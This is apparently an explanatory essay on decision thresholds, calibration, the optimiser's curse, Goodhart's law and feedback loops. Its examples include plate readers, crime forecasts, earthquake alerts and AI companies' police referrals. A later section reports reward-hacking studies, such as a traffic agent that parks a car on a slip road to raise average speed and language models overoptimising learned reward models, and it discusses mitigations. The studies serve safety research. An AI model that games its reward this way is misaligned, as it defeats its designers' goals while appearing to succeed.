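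The inspector general does not consider the figures a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. The Axon software lets an officer choose only one outcome per alert, and it records "no action taken" if the officer chooses nothing. When several patrol cars attend the same stop, their officers can log different results. For 1,182 alerts the recorded action did not match what had happened, and the outcome counts add up to more than 5,911. About a tenth of patrol cars also carry roof-mounted cameras, which record no outcomes.

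It is uncertain how many innocent drivers police stopped. 404 Media put the number at 161, but the inspector general counted alerts that proved wrong on investigation and did not state how many led to a stop. The data also cannot show how many of the 337 stolen cars police would have found without the readers.

### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of where crime will happen, with places and shifts instead of bags. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* tested predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a square about 500 feet across and a police shift of just over 11 hours. The journalists counted a prediction as correct if someone later reported a crime of that type in that square during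 that shift. They used 600-foot squares to allow for imprecise addresses, which favoured the software.

Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes the software predicted | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
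| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

Deterrence can't explain the result in Plainfield, although it could in a city where officers followed the predictions and their patrols prevented the predicted crimes, making correct predictions look wrong. Geolitica claimed that patrols have this effect. Plainfield had supplied records of when officers visited the predicted squares, so the journalists could remove all 129 predictions that coincided with a patrol from the original 23,760. They saw no significant change when they repeated the analysis with those predictions included. Police officials also said that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that the visits were coincidences.

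The journalists could compare the predictions only with reported crimes. The Markup cites an official estimate that 41% of victims of violent crime tell the police. If unreported robberies and assaults fell inside the predicted squares as often as reported ones, the 0.6% would rise to about 1.4%.

The success rate is low partly because the software made 80 predictions a day, while residents reported about one crime a day of the types it covered. Even if each of the 336 reported crimes had matched a separate prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. A fairer test of the model is the share of crimes it predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. To judge whether 10% is good, a police chief would need to know how many crimes officers would have predicted by drawing the same number of squares from experience. Police in Elgin, Illinois, also tried the software, and many officers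 there thought their own predictions were similar. When the department complained, the company warned that the product might not be particularly effective where there is little crime.

### Where to set the threshold

A precision of 2% can be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm and a miss is a disaster. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, C_false the harm of acting when there is no danger, and C_miss the extra harm of failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it does needless harm only if the danger is not real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is better when

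p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability of danger. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

The earlier bag-screening example valued a weapon found at 100 points and put the harm of a false alarm at 2, so its threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. This threshold applies to each alarm separately, so the district has to look at the alarms that the loose setting adds. There are 400 of them, of which six, or 1.5%, are real. These extra alarms do more harm than good, which is why the full objective favoured the original setting. An average can hide this. Across all the loose setting's alarms, 7.7% are real, which is well above the threshold, but only because the confident alarms raise the average.

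In the invented camera network, 2.5% of the alerts that reach the police are real. That is above a 2% threshold, but an armed response probably does more harm than a bag search. If it did 5 points of harm, the threshold would be 4.8%, and the district should not send officers on these alerts without further checks.

C_miss also depends on how much harm the response can prevent. If officers who answered a correct alert prevented only a tenth of the harm, C_miss would be 10 points instead of 100. With a false alarm still at 2 points, the threshold would rise from 2% to 17%. People who set a very low threshold because the danger is terrible are assuming that the response works.

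False alarms can become more harmful as they accumulate, because each one takes staff away from other work. According to *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, the motoring site Guessing Headlights' account of a police report, plate readers in Oakland, California, produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025. The police left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they could not respond to them all. The formula treats each alarm in isolation, so it does not account for the limited number of officers.

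A better model can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. In November 2026, OpenAI released software that looks for images of child sexual abuse. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in the company's early internal tests, the software sent reviewers 48% fewer images than the existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to be abusive as those flagged by the existing system. These are the developer's own results, but an outside tester could make the same comparison.

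### When the probability is wrong

The formula works only if p is a real probability. Suppose a model ranks bags well but makes every low score four times its true value. A bag scored at 4% then has a 1% chance of holding a weapon. With a threshold of 2%, the district would search 1,000 such bags, find ten weapons and do 990 × 2 = 1,980 points of harm. Ignoring the bags would have done 10 × 100 = 1,000 points of harm. The rule has nearly doubled the harm, and a test of ranking alone, such as the AUC, would not reveal the problem.

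Scores that are too low cause misses. If 1,000 bags are scored at 1% but really have a 5% chance of holding a weapon, the district would search none of them and miss about 50 weapons, for a total of 50 × 100 = 5,000 points. Searching them all would have produced about 950 false alarms, for a total of 950 × 2 = 1,900 points.

A model that was well calibrated can drift into either error when conditions shift. If only the base rate has changed, there is a simple correction:

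corrected odds = odds from the old score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose the model learned from schools where 0.5% of bags held a weapon, and is then installed in a district where only 0.1% do. At any given score, the odds that a bag holds a weapon are about a fifth of what they were, so a bag scored at 2% now has a 0.4% chance of holding one. To keep searching only bags with at least a 2% chance, the new district would have to raise its threshold to about 9%. Courts made the mistake of not adjusting for local rates when they applied the Public Safety Assessment's standard thresholds in places with less violent reoffending.

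The correction assumes that weapons and harmless bags each produce the same kinds of scans as before. If the school gives every pupil a new laptop that resembles a weapon on the scan, the false-alarm rate rises, and the school needs new data to measure the increase. New data on rare dangers accumulate slowly. A district that finds two guns a year would need 50 years to collect 100 examples.

### The 2023 earthquakes in Turkey

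Google's earthquake warnings failed in Turkey because the system's estimate of the magnitude was far too low. When the motion sensors in many Android phones in one area detect shaking at once, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, then send warnings ahead of the slower, more damaging waves. People who can expect strong shaking should get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is silenced. Those who can expect only light shaking get a "Be Aware" notice, which does not override the silent setting.

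At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. It and a second large earthquake later that day killed more than 55,000 people. The BBC reported in July 2025 that about ten million people had been close enough to the first earthquake to receive Google's stronger alert, with up to 35 seconds' warning. Google sent that alert to 469 of them. Around half a million received the weaker notice, which was unlikely to wake anyone.

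Google's researchers report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, Barski and colleagues, Science, 2025) that their phone-based system detected the magnitude-7.8 earthquake but estimated its magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude-7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. With estimates that low, a sensible threshold for the stronger alert still produced the wrong decision for almost everyone. Lowering the threshold enough to compensate would have meant waking whole cities for minor tremors.

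This weakness was hard to see from the system's record on false alarms. The researchers counted only three of its 1,279 earthquake alerts up to March 2024 as false, and thunderstorms caused two of those. Very large earthquakes are so rare that a system can run for years before anyone learns how it handles one.

After the disaster, Google revised the algorithm and ran it on data from the first earthquake. In that simulation it sent ten million of the stronger alerts and 67 million of the weaker ones. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the revised system would perform in a different earthquake, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. We also cannot know how many people could have reached safety in 35 seconds.

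### When an AI company calls the police

AI companies now face the same choice of threshold when a user's conversations suggest violence. In 2025, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI used software to flag conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others, and human reviewers then decided whether the threat was imminent enough to report to the police.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that software flagged the user's conversations as possible warnings of violence and employees reviewed them, but the company closed the account without contacting the police. OpenAI said it had not identified "credible or imminent planning". The software had therefore raised an alarm, and the threat was missed because people then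 applied a stricter threshold.

After the shooting, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that it had already loosened that threshold "several months ago". According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company said it would report the attacker's first account to police if it found it today. It disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the first was banned.

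OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" for a referral, with the same flexibility about what the user has to mention. Mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. The policy does not give a probability, so outsiders cannot tell how sure reviewers have to be.

A looser threshold catches more attackers but also reports more people who would never have hurt anyone. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, predicted this in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He recalled that automated reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their own children in the bath.

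To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million users discuss violence in some form and ten of them will attack someone. If the company refers nine of the ten, and wrongly refers just 0.1% of the others, the police receive nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. This policy could still be right if a missed attack were 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral. Referral would then be justified when the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%, and about 0.9% of these referrals are real. But the comparison again depends on whether the police could find and stop the attacker, and on how much a visit harms a person who was writing fiction or asking for help.

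The company can also take milder steps, each with its own threshold because the harm from a mistake differs. Ending a conversation by mistake does the user little harm, so the company can do it on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police. OpenAI announced more such steps on 30 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. But a determined user can easily get around measures limited to the company's own service, as the attacker's second account shows.

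Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the new police threshold is better. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without those conversations, nobody outside the company and the investigation can assess how clear the danger looked in June 2025, or how many harmless users write similar things.

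OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number could have risen because detection improved, the threshold fell or more users talked about violence. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, then an update every six months (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). To estimate precision, readers would need to know how many of the people referred posed a real threat, which OpenAI can learn only if the police report back.

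## Why stronger optimisation favours the model's mistakes

Suppose a police force compares 100 patrol plans and adopts the one with the best predicted result. That plan will probably do worse than predicted, even if the force's predictions are right on average. Every prediction contains some error, and the top-ranked plan is likely to be one whose error made it look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates is enough to cause it.

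### The best-looking option

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, not the original 0.22, when the true values are separated by 1.

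A formula gives the size of the effect if true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero:

E[true value | estimate] = estimate × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the true values, which measures how much the options really differ, and τ² is the variance of the errors. The fraction is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences.

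If σ and τ are both 1 for the 100 patrol plans, the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate averages about 3.5. The fraction is one half, so that plan's true value averages only about 1.8.

Adopting the best-looking plan is still sensible, because a plan picked at random would have an average value of zero. Considering more plans also helps. With 1,000 plans, the true value of the best-looking one would average about 2.3, but its estimate would average 4.6, so the overstatement grows along with the benefit.

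The curse is worse when some options are harder to measure than others. Suppose the force tests half of the 100 plans in large districts, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half in small districts, where it is 2. The highest estimate from the large districts averages 2.5, and that plan's true value averages 2.0. The highest estimate from the small districts averages 5.0, but that plan's true value averages 1.0. If the force goes by the raw estimates, it will almost always pick a badly measured plan and get about half the benefit it would have got from the top plan in the large districts.

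Developers face the same problem when they compare versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions of a weapon detector each have a true detection rate of 80%, and a developer tests each version on a different set of 50 weapons. On average, the highest score will be about 90%. This overestimate tends to be larger for rare dangers, because developers have fewer examples to test on.

### Why crime falls in chosen hot spots

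Police often send extra patrols to the blocks with the most recorded crime in the previous year. A block's count depends partly on lasting conditions and partly on luck, such as a hot summer or one active burglar. Blocks with the highest counts tend to have had bad luck as well as bad conditions, and nothing makes the bad luck repeat. Their counts would usually fall the next year even if the police did nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

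Suppose the blocks in a city average 20 crimes a year, and half of the variance between blocks in any one year is luck. The police choose to patrol blocks that averaged 40. Half of the excess over the city average was luck, so without patrols these blocks should average 30 the next year, a fall of 25%. If they average 26 with patrols, the patrols appear to have reduced crime by 35%, but they reduced it only from 30 to 26, or by 13%.

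Vital City describes a similar gap in New York. The police department typically credited its deployments to high-crime zones with reducing crime by 20% to 44%, based on comparing each zone with the same period a year earlier. A more rigorous analysis put the reduction at 10% to 14%. Regression to the mean may not explain the whole gap, because comparing with the previous year also counts any citywide fall in crime as an effect of the programme. A department could avoid both errors by listing twice as many hot spots as it can patrol and choosing at random which half to patrol.

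### Four ways a measure stops tracking its goal

Random error is only one reason why optimising a measure can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four such reasons, which often occur together.

- Regressional: choosing for a high measure also chooses for noise in the measure, as with the hot spots. Every inexact measure has this problem to some degree.
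- Extremal: optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ambulance crews that take 8 to 15 minutes to arrive, the faster ones may save more patients. A service that demands four minutes may get crews who leave before the dispatcher has confirmed the address.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing whatever linked it to the goal. Streets with neighbourhood-watch signs may have fewer burglaries because the residents know each other. A council that puts up signs elsewhere would get more signs but no fewer burglaries.
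- Adversarial: other people have goals of their own and respond to the measure. Officers who reclassify thefts are one example. If a city pays for every gun that residents hand in, someone may build cheap guns to sell to it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers regressional failures the easiest to deal with, because a statistical adjustment can correct for noise. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

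### When a few errors are enormous

The calculation for the patrol plans assumes normal errors, which are almost never more than a few standard deviations from zero. Some other errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, such as those of a sensor that works for years and then gives an absurd reading. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows.

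When prediction errors are normally distributed, a very high estimate usually comes from both a good true value and a favourable error, because a moderate amount of both is much more likely than a huge amount of either. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high estimate more often comes from one huge error.

Suppose sensors estimate the risk at 10,000 locations, with σ and τ again equal to 1, and ten faulty sensors add between 20 and 1,000 points to their estimates. A threshold of 3 would select about 180 locations. About 170 of these have working sensors, and their average true risk is about 1.8. A threshold of 10 would select only the ten locations with faulty sensors, which are no riskier than average. Raising the threshold from 3 to 10 therefore removes every useful alarm, although a higher threshold normally makes alarms more trustworthy.

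*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the true value and the error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the options above the threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising with the threshold. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that true values and errors are probably not independent in practice.

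Optimising a measure can also damage the goal it stands for. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Damage could occur if the largest errors coincide with real harm. For example, the patrol plan with the biggest fall in recorded crime might be the one that frightened residents out of calling the police.

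### Systems that learn to act

Developers fit most deployed risk scores once, on past cases, and then someone sets a threshold. Selection effects apply to these scores whenever people pick the highest-scoring cases, the worst places or the best version of a model. Good calibration offers some protection, because cases chosen by a well-calibrated score match their predicted risk on average. But a model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated at the highest scores, where developers have few past cases to check.

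Systems trained to act can engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on their stated objective in ways their designers did not want. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts how it chooses actions to earn more reward. It can bring about situations that are rare in past data, including some where the reward is high but the outcome is bad. A program that controls traffic could do this, but a pretrial risk score could not because it takes no actions.

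*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of reward hacking. The researchers built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained programs on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. They varied the optimisation pressure mainly by changing the size of the neural network.

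In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The program was meant to produce short commutes and smooth driving, but it was rewarded for the cars' average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join. The average commute became much longer because the waiting car never finished its journey.

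In the pandemic simulation, the program received daily test results and chose among five levels of restrictions for a population based on Austin, Texas. Its reward covered health and the economy but left out political consequences. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward because it restricted people before they could see much sign of infection. Whether this is a failure is debatable, since someone who gave less weight to political consequences might prefer the larger network's policy.

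The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. It did not fall in the other four cases. Checking whether the faulty and true rewards were correlated would not have separated the two groups, because the rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs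 of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They then optimised answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For the second method, the curve was

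gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly errors eat into it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores.

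Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal failures. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its training data, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because if the errors were all independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the smaller model's score, only more slowly, as it does for the patrol plans.

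These experiments are now old, and none of them measured harm to people. The language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, the gold standard was itself a model, and the traffic and pandemic results came from small networks in simulators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that performance also rises and then falls under some newer methods, which train a chatbot directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

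*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking that fits these cases. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some known policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the known policy. In the traffic case, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes while people drive normally. The correlation breaks down only when a car stops indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

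*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted mix of real quality and an irrelevant feature that people happened to prefer. In one example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers, although the reward looked predictive beforehand. For a similar case, suppose the reward is 60% quality and 40% confident tone, and a chatbot can give one of three answers.

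| Answer | Quality | Confident tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Good but hesitant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre but confident | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The reward correctly ranks the poor answer last, so it would look useful in a test. But a chatbot trained hard on it would still learn to give the mediocre answer.

Developers cannot yet calculate how much human feedback would make a given amount of optimisation safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data, and describes accurate laws as a future goal.

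### Correcting the estimates

The most direct remedy for the optimiser's curse is to multiply each estimate by σ²/(σ² + τ²) before acting on it. Smith and Winkler recommend a general Bayesian form of this correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options differ. For the 100 patrol plans, the correction would reduce the best estimate from 3.5 to 1.8, which is what the force would get from that plan on average.

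If all the estimates are equally noisy, they all shrink by the same factor. This corrects the benefit the force expects, but the force still chooses the same plan. When the noise differs, noisier estimates shrink more. The estimate for the best small-district plan shrinks from 5.0 to 1.0 and the estimate for the best large-district plan only from 2.5 to 2.0, so the force would now pick the better, large-district plan.

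Shrinkage can fail if the assumed variances are wrong. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the right factor would be 0.2, and an estimate of 3 should shrink to 0.6, not 1.5. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its version of shrinkage worked better than existing methods in simulations and at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But a company that runs many experiments can learn how much their true results vary, while a police force testing its first three patrol plans has little data for estimating this. Shrinkage also doesn't correct a wrong label, so if a model uses arrests to measure crime, shrinkage can improve its estimate of arrests but won't fix the mismatch between arrests and crime.

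A decision-maker can also penalise uncertainty, for instance by subtracting twice the standard deviation of the error from each estimate. The best plan from the small districts then scores about 1.0 and the best from the large districts 1.5, so the force again picks the better plan. This works only if the stated uncertainty is right, and a model can report low uncertainty yet be wrong about situations its training data did not cover. The penalty also favours whatever people have already measured well. If a city used it to decide where to send help, small or newly built neighbourhoods would get less help regardless of need.

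For systems trained to act, Pan and colleagues suggest optimising against a range of possible rewards instead of just one, though they did not test this. The approach could help only if at least some of those rewards counted the harm in question.

### Limiting how far a system moves

Developers can keep a trained system close to a policy whose results they already know. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

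Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for a related approach. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the known policy. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, another measure of difference, applied to the situations each policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the known policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)).

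Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a D of 1 has a true gain of at least 0.375. A policy that moves further might have a proxy gain of 1.5 and a D of 9. For that policy, the formula guarantees only a true gain of at least −0.375, so it could be worse than the policy it replaced.

They tested several penalties on simulated tasks, including versions of three tasks from Pan and colleagues. In the insulin task they reversed the roles of the rewards, so that the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The table gives the median true reward for the best version of each penalty. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

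| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty for reaching different situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both kinds of penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. But in the pandemic and insulin tasks, the program with the penalty on actions performed about as well as it had at the start. A program that gives slightly less insulin than the known policy at every step is still acting much like that policy, but the differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results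 for the penalty strength that produced the best true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way.

The KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the known policy takes a certain action once in a million times, and an error gives that action a reward of a million points. A policy that takes the action once in a thousand times and otherwise copies the known policy earns about 1,000 extra points on average without doing any more good. Its KL divergence from the known policy is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the reward has a heavy tail under the known policy. They examined two open-source reward models and found mostly light tails, so this failure may be uncommon in present chatbots, but they warn that the errors of future reward models could be different.

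Staying close to current practice also preserves its faults. If a police force already stops too many innocent people, a system allowed to depart only slightly from current practice will also stop too many.

Stopping training early is a cruder way to limit movement. Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. With a smooth curve like theirs, a developer could stop near the peak. But finding the peak requires some measurement of the true goal, and if the true goal were easy to measure, the developer would have less need of a proxy. A stopping point that was safe for a small network may also be too late for a larger one, because the abrupt falls that Pan and colleagues saw came with increases in network size.

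### Keeping a second measure out of training

A developer can also keep a second measure only for checking. A traffic authority that trains a system on average speed could separately record how long journeys take, and would soon notice the cars stuck on the slip road. For the 100 patrol plans, an independent second measurement of the winning plan would average 1.8, showing that the first estimate of 3.5 was too high.

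The check is weaker if the two measures share errors. If half of the error variance were common to both, the second measurement would average about 2.7 and appear to confirm much of the false gain. For instance, recorded burglaries and recorded robberies both fall when residents stop calling the police. A survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime would be a better check on either.

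The second measure also loses its value as a check if developers use it to choose between versions. A developer who keeps trying new versions until one passes may end up with one that scored well on both measures by chance. The developer would then need a third measure, or new data, to find out how good that version is.

A developer who has no second measure of outcomes might look for unusual behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared a program's actions with those of a trusted policy and tested them on five traffic and pandemic tasks. The best result was an AUC of 89%, but every detector they reported fell below 60%, close to chance, on at least one task, and none was the best on all five.

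## How predictions change the data and the outcome

When police patrol the areas a forecast identifies, they record the crimes they find there, and those records help train the next forecast. Some predictions also change the outcome itself, because people who see someone's score treat that person differently. In both cases the prediction partly shapes the data collected afterwards, so those data are a poor test of whether it was right.

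### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the police loop as an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area, and each ball represents a recorded crime. Each day in the model has three steps.

1. The force draws a ball at random and sends its only officer to the area of that colour.
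2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The force puts the ball back. If the officer found a crime, it adds another ball of the same colour.

An area's share of the balls is therefore both its share of recorded crime and its chance of getting the next patrol.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the starting records and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with at least three-quarters of the patrols. The officer learns nothing about the area not visited, so nothing corrects an early imbalance.

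If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the second area. When patrols are evenly split, officers find 10 crimes in the first area for every 11 in the second, so the first area supplies 47.6% of new records. Once its share of patrols falls to 47.6%, it supplies only 45.2% of new records, and its share keeps falling.

This result describes where the process ends, but getting there can take a long time. If each area starts with 100 records, the first area's share of patrols would typically fall to a third only after the second area had about 200,000 records. The process is faster if the crime rates are further apart, or if the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

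Ensign and colleagues also simulated pairs of areas in Oakland, California, with 1% of the balls disappearing each day. In one pair, police had recorded 609 past drug incidents in the first area and seven in the second. Health surveys suggested that drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area, which would justify sending it 61% of the patrols. In the simulation, the first area's share went to 100%.

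### Adding residents' reports

Real police data also include crimes that residents report, and those reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let a and b be the two crime rates, with b the higher, and let w be the weight of residents' reports in the data. Crimes that officers find then have weight 1 − w. In the long run, the first area's share of patrols is

share = ν − √(ν² − w × a / Δ),

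where Δ = (1 − w) × (b − a) and ν = 1/2 + w × (a + b) / (2Δ).

With crime rates of 10% and 11% and a weight of 10% on reports, Δ is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and ν is 0.5 + 0.021/0.018 = 1.667. The share is

1.667 − √(2.778 − 1.111) = 1.667 − 1.291 = 0.376.

The first area gets about 38% of the patrols although it has about 48% of the crime. Residents' reports stop its share of patrols from falling to zero, but the crimes that officers find still reduce it.

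Giving reports half the weight would raise the first area's share to 46%, which is nearly right. But if the second area had three times as much crime as the first, the same weight would give the first area only 18% of the patrols, although it had 25% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues point out that forecasts are most useful when areas differ, since otherwise a force could spread its patrols evenly.

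### Correcting for where patrols went

Their remedy is to discard some records of the crimes that officers find, in proportion to how often officers go to each area. Suppose two areas both have a crime rate of 10%, and the first gets 900 of every 1,000 patrols. Officers find 90 crimes there and ten in the second area. The force then discards 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's, which leaves nine from each. It does not need to discard residents' reports, because they do not depend on patrols.

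A police force could apply this correction without access to a vendor's code, because it only filters the input data. When Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, the software that later became Geolitica, the forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct split instead of moving ever further from it. The filter discards a lot of data, 82 of 100 records in the example above. A force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

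The correction assumes that a patrol is equally likely to uncover a given crime in either area, and that residents' reports match the true crime rates. If officers search more people in one area and so find twice as many offences per visit, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work under those conditions. The correction also aims to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which may not be the allocation that prevents the most crime.

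### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

Ensign and colleagues built on an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime for every day of 2011 in *To predict and serve?* (2016). For comparison, Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population matching the city's residents. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although their estimated drug use was about the same.

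The algorithm produced this disparity without a feedback loop, by reproducing a pattern already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted places then grew over time.

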